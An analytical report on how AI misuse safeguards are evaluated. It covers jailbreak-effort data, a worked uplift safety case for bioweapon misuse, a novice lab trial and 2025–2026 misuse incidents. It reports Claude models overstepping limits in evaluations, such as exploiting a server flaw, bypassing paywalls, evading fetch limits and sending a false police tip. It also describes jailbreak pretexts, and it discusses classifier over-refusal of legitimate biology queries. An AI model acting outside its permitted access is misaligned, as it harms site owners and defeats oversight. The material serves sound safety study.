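The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes tests in which the institute's staff posed as attackers. They found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested, but the effort required varied. On biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system using a publicly known flaw. Another, released six months later, required a new jailbreak and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as much work.

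This is progress, but it isn't an industry-wide trend. The institute doesn't name the two systems, and it found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent ones. It attributes the difference mostly to how much each developer had invested in its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

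Protection also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of the institute's researchers, Davies (2025) reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason may be that subjects with fewer harmless uses are easier to block without inconveniencing people. A developer that cites its biology result as evidence of "strong safeguards" in general is therefore citing the subject it protects best. Davies also found models with open weights about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

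The institute's 7 hours and the 33 hours in Anthropic's public challenge aren't directly comparable, since the systems and questions may differ. Professional attackers are also probably faster than most of the public, so hours should be reported with a description of the attackers. Anthropic found that jailbreaks usually degraded the model's answers, but the institute's jailbreaks produced information nearly as accurate as an unguarded model's. It would therefore be unwise to rely on degradation as a second line of defence.

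Seven hours is short compared with the weeks or months that Anthropic assumes a weapons project takes. The protection therefore depends on most would-be attackers lacking an expert's skill, and on the developer fixing each flaw before attackers hear of it.

### Evidence about theft and evidence about misuse

In May 2025 Anthropic announced the classifiers together with more than 100 controls to keep people from stealing the model's weights. The evidence for the classifiers has almost nothing in common with the evidence for those controls.

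| Claim | Evidence in May 2025 | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks are much harder to find | Red teaming and block rates | Misuse |
| Anthropic can repair its filters quickly | The experiment with 16,000 prompts | Misuse |
| Monitoring can reveal jailbreaks in use | A description of the methods | Misuse, without a measured result |
| Most attackers would struggle to steal the weights | Lists of controls, penetration tests, outside audits, certificates such as ISO 27001 | Theft |
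| Limits on outgoing data will in time make theft easy to detect | A description of a preliminary version | Theft, without a measured result |
| Anthropic devotes enough staff to security | 5.2% of employees, where its standard anticipated 5–10% | Theft, but a measure of effort rather than success |

Auditing the security of the weights and red teaming the classifier test different safeguards, so a good result on one is not evidence that the other works. Even if 10,000 hours of red teaming failed to get past the classifier, an employee might still be able to take the weights.

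The overall conclusion needs both kinds of evidence. Anthropic lists seven ways someone might get sustained help with a weapon. Two of them begin with stolen weights, and for those the company relies on its security controls. A third is abuse of a trusted customer's exemption, which depends on whom Anthropic approves and whether that customer guards its access key. Combining these separate findings is sound, but it would be a mistake to treat the certificates as evidence that the classifiers work.

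Anthropic's announcement makes it easier to confuse protection against theft with protection against misuse, because it describes the whole standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". That phrase refers to people who might steal the model's weights, whereas the misuse tests mostly concerned people with basic training. Some press coverage also merged the two. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, called the package "tighter security measures" to reduce misuse, under a subheading that credited "a filter and limited outbound traffic" with preventing theft of the weights. Limiting outbound traffic helps prevent theft, but the filter does not.

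### Testers, attackers and shared jailbreaks

Paid testers have both advantages and disadvantages compared with real attackers. In the January 2025 study, they knew how the system was built and learned which of their answers had passed, while a novice usually can't tell whether a model's advice is correct. But Anthropic chose them partly for their ethical judgment, and they could collect their money with half-detailed answers. A jailbreak might also be worth more to a criminal than to the bounty programme, so Anthropic planned to monitor what jailbreaks sell for. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, so the scores may overstate how much dangerous help testers got.

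The institute's 10-minute case shows that the hours spent discovering a jailbreak matter little once it is public. Anthropic replies that it will notice and fix public jailbreaks quickly. It forecast that highly effective ones would be available on at most one day in five to ten, or roughly 37 to 73 days a year. The actual number of days, if published, would be better evidence than another block rate.

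Block rates also become outdated. The 98.3% came from attacks people had designed against an older system, and new attackers have no reason to repeat them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a jailbreak prompted the US restrictions on the two models in June, and that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This rate covers only that one technique, which Anthropic already knew about.

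Whether a model refuses or answers doesn't establish whether harm was prevented or caused, since the person refused may have been a curious student and the person answered may have gained nothing useful. The institute warns that its measure of compliance doesn't capture whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. In a small Anthropic trial, novices with a jailbroken model planned no better than novices with only internet search.

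### The cost to biologists

The 2026 study's refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but the refusals aren't spread evenly. If biology made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, one biology request in 20 would be refused, and the rate for a virologist could be much higher.

The overall rate at which Fable 5's safeguards triggered is a misleading guide to how often they blocked biology queries. Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says that under 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, writes that at launch the company blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to an older model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from two testing firms. Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, while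 Artificial Analysis saw the older model take over on about 8% of its general tasks, mostly science questions. These figures are compatible because each is a percentage of a different total. They also show that the low refusal rate from January did not carry over to a stronger model with stricter settings.

Anthropic defends the false alarms by saying that it chose strict settings so that it could release the model quickly, and that dangerous biology requests are unusually hard to tell from legitimate ones. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom. People with bad intentions can disguise dangerous requests as such research. These reasons justify some false alarms, but they don't establish how many are acceptable.

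In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model as a result, with most of the benefit in everyday health and educational questions. Dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed restricted. If the blocks that disappeared were all false alarms, other people lost no protection. Checking that requires new red teaming, because tests of the stricter classifier can't show what the looser one lets through.

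In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Researchers who keep using Claude can seek an exemption. Under the 2025 rules, they needed an established relationship with Anthropic, proof that their organisation was legitimate, basic security measures and a record of following the usage policy. A drug company can meet those conditions far more easily than a graduate student working on the same virus.

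## A worked safety case for safeguards against misuse

A developer that knows how many hours its classifiers withstand attack still has to decide whether that is long enough to justify releasing the model. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute asks what developers should measure and what result they should require for a given level of risk. The institute has published a general procedure for gathering the evidence, and its staff helped write an example of a complete safety case.

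### Five principles

The procedure in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A developer whose policy forbids cyberattacks would write that its safeguards must prevent users from carrying them out with the model. It should also name the attackers it has in mind and its assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop people with access from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from getting access, and some keep the others effective over time.
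3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red teaming, fixed sets of requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of this evidence or check what the developer gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new jailbreaks after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim in step 1. The institute suggests showing the reasoning to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with redactions if necessary.

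The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers. The institute leaves out security against model theft, so the procedure covers only use restrictions. It also does not set a pass mark.

### The hypothetical developer

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to set a pass mark. Its example is a hypothetical developer that sells online access to an AI assistant. Tests have shown that the assistant, without safeguards, could help people cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to show that its safeguards work. It can't argue that the assistant isn't capable enough to be dangerous, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) calls an inability safety case.

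The attacker in this safety case is a novice working alone, with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The argument is meant to fit various kinds of harm, but the details mostly suit biological weapons.

The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, and checks customers' identities. It bans people who keep making suspicious requests, and it reports the worst cases to the police. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

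### Measuring the effort of evasion

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack, and keep it from the team that builds the safeguards. A red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got the assistant to fulfil in a given time. The developer combines these curves and extends them to estimate what longer efforts would achieve.

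Clymer and colleagues want any error in the test to overstate the danger. Testers may start with the easiest requests, reword them freely, and look for jailbreaks online or buy them. Contractors own no shares in the company and earn a bonus for raising the estimated risk. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

Two of the safeguards need special treatment:

- **Bans.** Real bans would waste the testers' time, so the system tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their hours. A separate red team sets the penalty by trying to get round the identity checks. Experts then adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.
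- **Daily patches.** A tester with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list before the next patch, whereas a novice can supposedly make use of only about three answers a day. During the test the developer therefore patches every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first.

### From effort to expected harm

The *uplift model* turns the red team's results into an estimate of harm. It has seven inputs:

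| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| *T* | Time a novice invests in an attempt, with probability density *f*(*t*) | Threat experts |
| *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* if nobody has the assistant | Threat experts |
| *p*ₚᵣₑ(*t*) | The same chance with the assistant and no safeguards | Threat experts, using tests of the assistant's abilities |
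| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per unit of time, without safeguards | Threat experts, using the same tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | The red team's curves |

The uplift *U* is the risk *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

*U* = *R*ₚₒₛₜ − *R*ₙₒₙₑ

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success over all the lengths of time that novices might invest:

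*R*ₙₒₙₑ = *aD* ∫ *p*ₙₒₙₑ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*ₚₒₛₜ = *aD* ∫ *p*ₚₒₛₜ(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

(Clymer and colleagues print *p*ₚᵣₑ in the formula for *R*ₙₒₙₑ, but their definitions call for *p*ₙₒₙₑ.) The last equation brings in the safeguards:

*p*ₚₒₛₜ(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*ₚᵣₑ(*r*/*Q*)

Without safeguards, a novice makes *r* requests in time *r*/*Q*. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) to the time the novice needs to reach the same point and the same chance of success.

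Taken literally, this equation puts *p*ₚₒₛₜ below *p*ₙₒₙₑ if evasion takes long enough, which wrongly implies that the assistant's existence makes attackers less dangerous. A real attacker would give up on the assistant and carry on without it, so a developer should never let *p*ₚₒₛₜ fall below *p*ₙₒₙₑ.

Before testing, the developer also converts the risk levels in its own framework into a numerical threshold. It may release the assistant only if *U* is below this threshold.

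### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose five novices a year attempt an attack, each spends 100 days on it, and a success kills 10,000 people. The chance of success grows in proportion to the time spent. After 100 days it reaches 0.1% without AI and 1% with an unrestricted assistant. The threshold is 100 additional expected deaths a year.

Without AI, the expected toll is 5 × 10,000 × 0.001 = 50 deaths a year. With the unrestricted assistant, it is 5 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 500, so the assistant adds 450. If evading the safeguards takes 70 of the 100 days, the novice has 30 days left for useful work and a 0.3% chance of success. The expected toll is then 150 deaths a year, 100 more than without AI.

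| Days lost to evasion | Chance of success | Expected deaths a year | Deaths the assistant adds | Below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 500 | 450 | No |
| 30 | 0.7% | 350 | 300 | No |
| 60 | 0.4% | 200 | 150 | No |
| 70 | 0.3% | 150 | 100 | Exactly at it |
| 80 | 0.2% | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| 90 | 0.1% | 50 | 0 | Yes |

In this example, how quickly the developer patches jailbreaks matters more than how hard any one jailbreak is to find. The conclusion flips if the novice loses 70 days to jailbreaking. The institute's expert needed about seven hours to jailbreak the better-protected of two systems. If one such jailbreak lasted for the whole project, the novice would lose less than a day, and the assistant would add almost 450 deaths. But if daily patches forced the novice to spend seven hours of each ten-hour working day finding a new jailbreak, the novice would lose 70 days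 in all.

Shared jailbreaks have the opposite effect. Suppose the safeguards normally take up 80% of the novice's time each day, so that the assistant adds 50 deaths. If a public jailbreak removes that delay on one day in ten, the figure rises to 90. Anthropic's 2025 forecast for its own classifiers goes up to one day in five, which would raise the figure to 130, above the threshold.

### When a new weakness appears

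The hypothetical developer follows three policies. It tests the safeguards before release and doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk is above the threshold. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is available. If it predicts from the team's results that the risk will pass the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

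Clymer and colleagues test whether a month is fast enough by simulating a sudden failure in which a universal jailbreak appears and the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Novices partway through an attempt start to make faster progress, but they still need time to finish. In the simulation, the risk passes the threshold after three months, so a developer that restricts access within one month stays below it.

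Both periods depend on assumptions, and the authors call the one-month limit arbitrary. If an attacker could do great damage within days of finding a jailbreak, a month would be much too long. They leave such threats as an open problem. This makes their approach a poor fit for much computer hacking, where a few answers may be enough to cause harm and there are many ways to cause it.

### What holds the argument up

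The safety case arranges all this as a tree of claims, each with its own support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the route studied | Experts' assessment of tests of its abilities |
| The requests in the test resemble those of real attackers | Experts' assessment |
| The red team is more capable than novices, has at least their resources and wants to succeed | Hiring, pay and access |
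| The assistant behaves in tests as it does in use | Arguments that it lacks the motive or the ability to deceive testers |
| The uplift model doesn't understate the risk, now or in the coming month | Experts' assessment |
| The developer will correct problems within a month | Its own policy |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Its own policy, and a judgment that no outsider seems likely to want to remove them and be able to |

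The red team's work is the most solid part of the safety case. Several other claims depend on experts whose judgments the reader can't check, and two depend on the developer keeping its commitments.

Only the last claim involves protecting the system. The uplift model covers the restricted service but not theft of the weights, the other route in the formula given earlier. A complete argument would therefore need a second safety case for the security of the weights.

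Some of the other support is weaker now. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that rare misbehaviour by the assistant was not a plausible threat, partly because it couldn't cause large-scale harm by itself. A developer would have to argue this again for a model like Mythos 5, given its behaviour in the institute's July test. The focus on novices is also harder to defend for a model that could help more capable attackers.

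### Which inputs anyone has measured

Red teams have measured part of *E*(*r*). They usually report the time taken to find a first universal jailbreak, whereas the model requires the total effort of evading safeguards for months while the developer bans accounts and patches jailbreaks.

There are only estimates for *a* and *D*. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, puts the annual chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic at 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%. Such an epidemic might kill 2.5 million people, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Together these figures give about 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000. Righetti then supposes an AI that enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps plan the attack. Without further safeguards, the annual chance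 of an epidemic would rise to 1.0% and expected deaths to 14,000 a year.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths rises by a similar factor, from 0.3% to 1.5%, if AI gains several abilities such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These estimates are based on careful judgment rather than measurement.

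Researchers can measure the chances of success with and without AI, at least for parts of an attack. Most have tested work done on paper. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) collected the public studies and calculated the ratio of people's performance with AI to their performance without it. The ratio was 2.5 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon with Claude Opus 4. It was 0.94 in an earlier study of attack planning with older models, so the people with AI did slightly worse. Many of the studies were small or lacked a proper comparison group.

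### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates with minimal laboratory experience, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off.

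The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and nobody to teach them. Their tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
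| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. People with AI also grew cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

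This effect is much smaller than the models' test scores suggested. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a novice may not recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

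The trial found no significant effect, but it could have missed a real one. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend *equivalence tests*, in which researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. The trial is informative about their example, a fivefold uplift, because the 95% range for completing the core tasks, 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, excludes it.

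The trial can also be compared with the invented example, which assumed a tenfold uplift. If the ratio were 2.62 instead, the unrestricted assistant would add about 81 deaths and stay below the threshold without safeguards. Added deaths would pass the threshold if the ratio exceeded 3.

The trial is only a baseline for later models. Models have improved since August 2025, and people have probably become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. However, they supplied the materials and equipment and split the work into separate tasks, so a real project would be harder to complete than the trial. Because they tested novices, their result also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist.

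The trial also provides some evidence about *Q*. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. A prompt isn't the same as a fulfilled harmful request, but the number is high enough that a developer should check the assumption that novices benefit from only three answers a day.

### A trial of the safeguard itself

Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI without classifiers with people who had no AI. That measures what the model adds, which is the most a safeguard could remove. To measure what the safeguard does remove, researchers would need at least three randomly assigned groups:

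- people with the internet but no AI
- people with the AI system and no safeguards
- people with the same system and every safeguard that the public version has, including bans and patches

The share of the uplift that the safeguards remove is then

(*p*ₚᵣₑ − *p*ₚₒₛₜ) / (*p*ₚᵣₑ − *p*ₙₒₙₑ)

In the invented example, with 70 days lost to evasion, this is (1.0 − 0.3) / (1.0 − 0.1), or about 78%.

The tasks would have to be harmless, but a normal classifier might let harmless requests through, which would wrongly make the safeguards look useless. The developer would therefore have to train the safeguards to block these substitute tasks as thoroughly as the real ones. People in the third group would need a reward for getting past the safeguards, time to try, and the freedom to look for jailbreaks online. They should also be able to switch to other AI systems, as real attackers can. A fourth group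 could receive a working jailbreak at the start, to show how much protection remains once one is public.

The main practical obstacle is the number of participants needed. Suppose unrestricted AI raised the success rate to 25% and the safeguards cut it to 10%. Researchers would need about 135 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the rates were 10% and 6%, they would need about 1,000. Counting the steps people complete would give more information per person than counting only those who finish. If the unrestricted model gives no measurable help, as with the core tasks in 2025, there is nothing for the safeguard to remove, so the trial can't evaluate it.

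Anthropic's small trial of novices with a jailbroken model covered part of this design. Vaccaro and colleagues list it as having eight people in each group, enough to detect only a very large effect.

### Objections and replies

A few determined people may account for most of the risk. In the invented example, suppose that four of the five novices spend 50 days each and the fifth spends 300, which keeps the average at 100 days. If evading the safeguards takes a one-time effort of 70 days, the four give up on the assistant, but the fifth has 230 days left and a 2.3% chance of success. The assistant then adds 200 deaths, twice the threshold, all through the fifth novice.

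The uplift model can handle this because *T* is a range of times rather than an average, but the experts have to get the long end of that range right. The model doesn't cover skilled attackers, whom Clymer and colleagues exclude. In Righetti's baseline, fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted have a laboratory doctorate in biology. If we multiply the rounded figures and ignore arrests, this group makes about half of the attempts by people able to build a virus. With strong AI help, their share falls to about a tenth because many more graduates become able to build one. That supports concentrating on less skilled people when judging what AI adds, although science graduates are not complete novices.

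Righetti also assumes that AI help would double the share of graduates who try, while Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed. If attempts doubled in the invented example, the assistant would add 250 deaths instead of 100 at 70 days of evasion.

A developer could also game the threshold by hiring a weak red team, training the safeguards on the test requests, or choosing inputs that give the answer it wants. Clymer and colleagues defend well against the first two by paying testers to succeed, keeping the requests secret from the safeguard team, and training on the testers' attacks only through the normal patches. But the developer still chooses the experts and sets the threshold. The threshold would be harder to game if the developer had to publish it and the experts' estimates before the red team started, and if outsiders reviewed them, as the institute recommends for the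 final justification.

The most serious objection is that guessed inputs can determine the result. For example, nobody knows the number of attempts a year to within a factor of ten. With one attempt a year instead of five, the unrestricted assistant in the example adds only 90 deaths and needs no safeguards. With ten attempts, the safeguards must take up 80 days of the novice's time instead of 70.

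Experts can also be wrong about things they know well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would succeed, about five times the actual rate. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 16%. These forecasts overstated the danger, which is safer than understating it, but later forecasts could understate it. For a repeat of the trial, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models.

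Clymer and colleagues concede that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest compensating with cautious inputs, though they warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Better methods of questioning experts can also help. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a range with each estimate, practise on calibration exercises and defend their reasoning to experienced forecasters. These steps show how uncertain the estimates are, but don't remove the uncertainty. A developer should therefore run the model across the whole range of plausible inputs and rely on the conclusion only if it holds for nearly all of them.

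Some of the missing information could come only from real attackers. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) separates evidence that a system could serve a harmful purpose, that it does so well, and that people use it that way. Laboratory trials and red teams provide the first two kinds. Estimating *a* and *T* requires records of what people have tried, which are incomplete because attackers hide what they do.

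## What reports of misuse and incidents show

Developers see more of what attackers attempt with AI models than anyone else, because the requests pass through their servers. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, continues a series of misuse reports that goes back about two and a half years, and Anthropic publishes similar ones. These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, but weaker evidence that safeguards work, because they mostly describe cases that somebody eventually caught.

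Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 differ in which control failed and who suffered first.

| Incident | What failed | First victims | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude Code | Use restrictions | Organisations that the spies attacked | Unknown, but some break-ins had already succeeded |
| Mass copying of Claude's answers | Controls on who could open accounts, and how many | Anthropic | Unknown, but the largest campaign was still running |
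| Claude's unintended actions on real websites | Limits on the model itself | The websites' owners | About two months in one case |
| Russian and Iranian influence operations | Use restrictions and a ban on access from both countries | Readers, and people whom the fakes impersonated | Unknown |

### Espionage through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used Claude Code, its tool for programmers. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into some of them. They used Claude to carry out the attacks as well as to advise on them.

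According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the campaign's operators got past Claude's refusals with a story that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them, and the company spent about ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

Nobody had broken into Anthropic or taken Claude's weights. Claude's refusals failed because it couldn't check the spies' story, which is the problem that vetted access is meant to solve. Monitoring detected the spies, but only after they had entered some organisations.

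The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic responded by notifying affected organisations, sharing its findings with governments and other companies, and adding classifiers. The notices may have helped the victims most, and Anthropic could send them only because it had records of what the attackers were doing. The new classifiers are harder to judge, but Anthropic could replay the campaign's prompts through them and report how far the attackers would have got before the first block.

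### Copying a model through its answers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced them through internet addresses and other details of the requests. This account comes from a competitor of the three laboratories.

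No weights left Anthropic's computers. The company's controls did not keep out customers from unsupported countries and people with false accounts, so this was mainly a failure of system protection. Testing whether Claude resists jailbreaks would have helped little, because requests that are harmless in themselves can still be useful for training a rival model.

Limits on each account would not have done much to stop the campaigns Anthropic found. Their sixteen million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could reach through honest use. Anthropic had to find patterns across accounts instead. It caught MiniMax's campaign, the largest, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But MiniMax had already collected many of the answers, and banning its accounts could not get them back.

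Copying Anthropic's work harmed the company first and may later harm other people. Anthropic argues that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible because the copier chooses which answers to train on, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. Testing it would require comparing how often the copy and the original help with harmful requests.

### A false tip to the police

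Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes cases that involved no intruder or malicious user. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

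In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found had minimal effect. In this case, the harm stayed small because nobody acted on the tip, so the outcome doesn't show that any control on Claude worked.

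Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) helps explain the delay. It was published on August 31, after more serious incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Until then, Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. A sample can give a fair estimate of how common a problem is and still miss most individual cases. If reviewers read a random 5% of transcripts and only one transcript contains a false police tip, there is a 95% chance they will miss it.

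By the end of August, Anthropic had a classifier that stops a model when it tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The classifier wouldn't necessarily stop a model from submitting a false form on a site it has permission to visit. In October the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which suggests that it did not yet trust its monitors to catch such actions in time. The suspension is a blunt measure, but an outsider could check it by trying to reach the internet from a test environment.

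### Influence operations with false fronts

The Russian operation in OpenAI's October report ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the operation's attempts to damage Ukraine's reputation and interfere in local politics. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government had to deny.

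The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to improve articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. Few people responded to the comments, but one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

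OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The Iranian operators did the same. A country block is therefore a weak control against anyone willing to hide where they are. ChatGPT also had little basis for refusing, because a request to polish an article looks the same from a real journalist as from a fake one. The Russian group had ChatGPT produce reports that discussed wages, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the group probably ran the think tank.

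The earliest Iranian article dates from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. Neither Johnson nor Antoniuk says when OpenAI first noticed the accounts. OpenAI may have missed them for more than a year, or it may have found them early and watched them to learn more. The published dates fit both explanations, although missing the accounts would reflect much worse on OpenAI's monitoring.

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a level 1 campaign in which false claims about ChatGPT's user data stayed on a single platform and got almost no response. Most campaigns OpenAI finds rate a 1 or 2, but the Russian campaign rated a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

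These ratings measure the campaign's reach, and ChatGPT may have contributed little to it. The Latin American think tank's employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, wrote most of its material. OpenAI thought both operations closely resembled operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. If so, banning the accounts made that work harder but left the operators with most of what they needed.

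### What a count of banned accounts means

The number of accounts a developer bans depends on how many people misuse the model and what share of them it detects:

banned accounts = harmful accounts × share detected

Suppose a developer bans 100 accounts one year and 150 the next. At least three explanations fit, with invented numbers:

| | Harmful accounts | Share detected | Banned | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
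| First year | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Second year, if misuse grew | 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 1,350 |
| Second year, if detection improved | 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 850 |
| Second year, if misuse fell and detection improved a lot | 600 | 25% | 150 | 450 |

The number of missed accounts matters most to potential victims, and it ranges from 450 to 1,350. A count of bans gives the minimum number of accounts that broke the rules, if the developer judged them correctly. It also shows that the developer acts on what it finds.

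Counting banned accounts is a poor way to measure misuse. The distillation campaigns used 24,000 accounts for three laboratories, so a ban total that included them would be almost no use for estimating how many people were misusing Claude. Counting groups is better, but that count depends on how the developer writes its reports. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in an online catalogue of malware, lists one group code for Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 for its September 2026 report. The difference isn't a trend, because the first report covered a single campaign and the second was a general survey.

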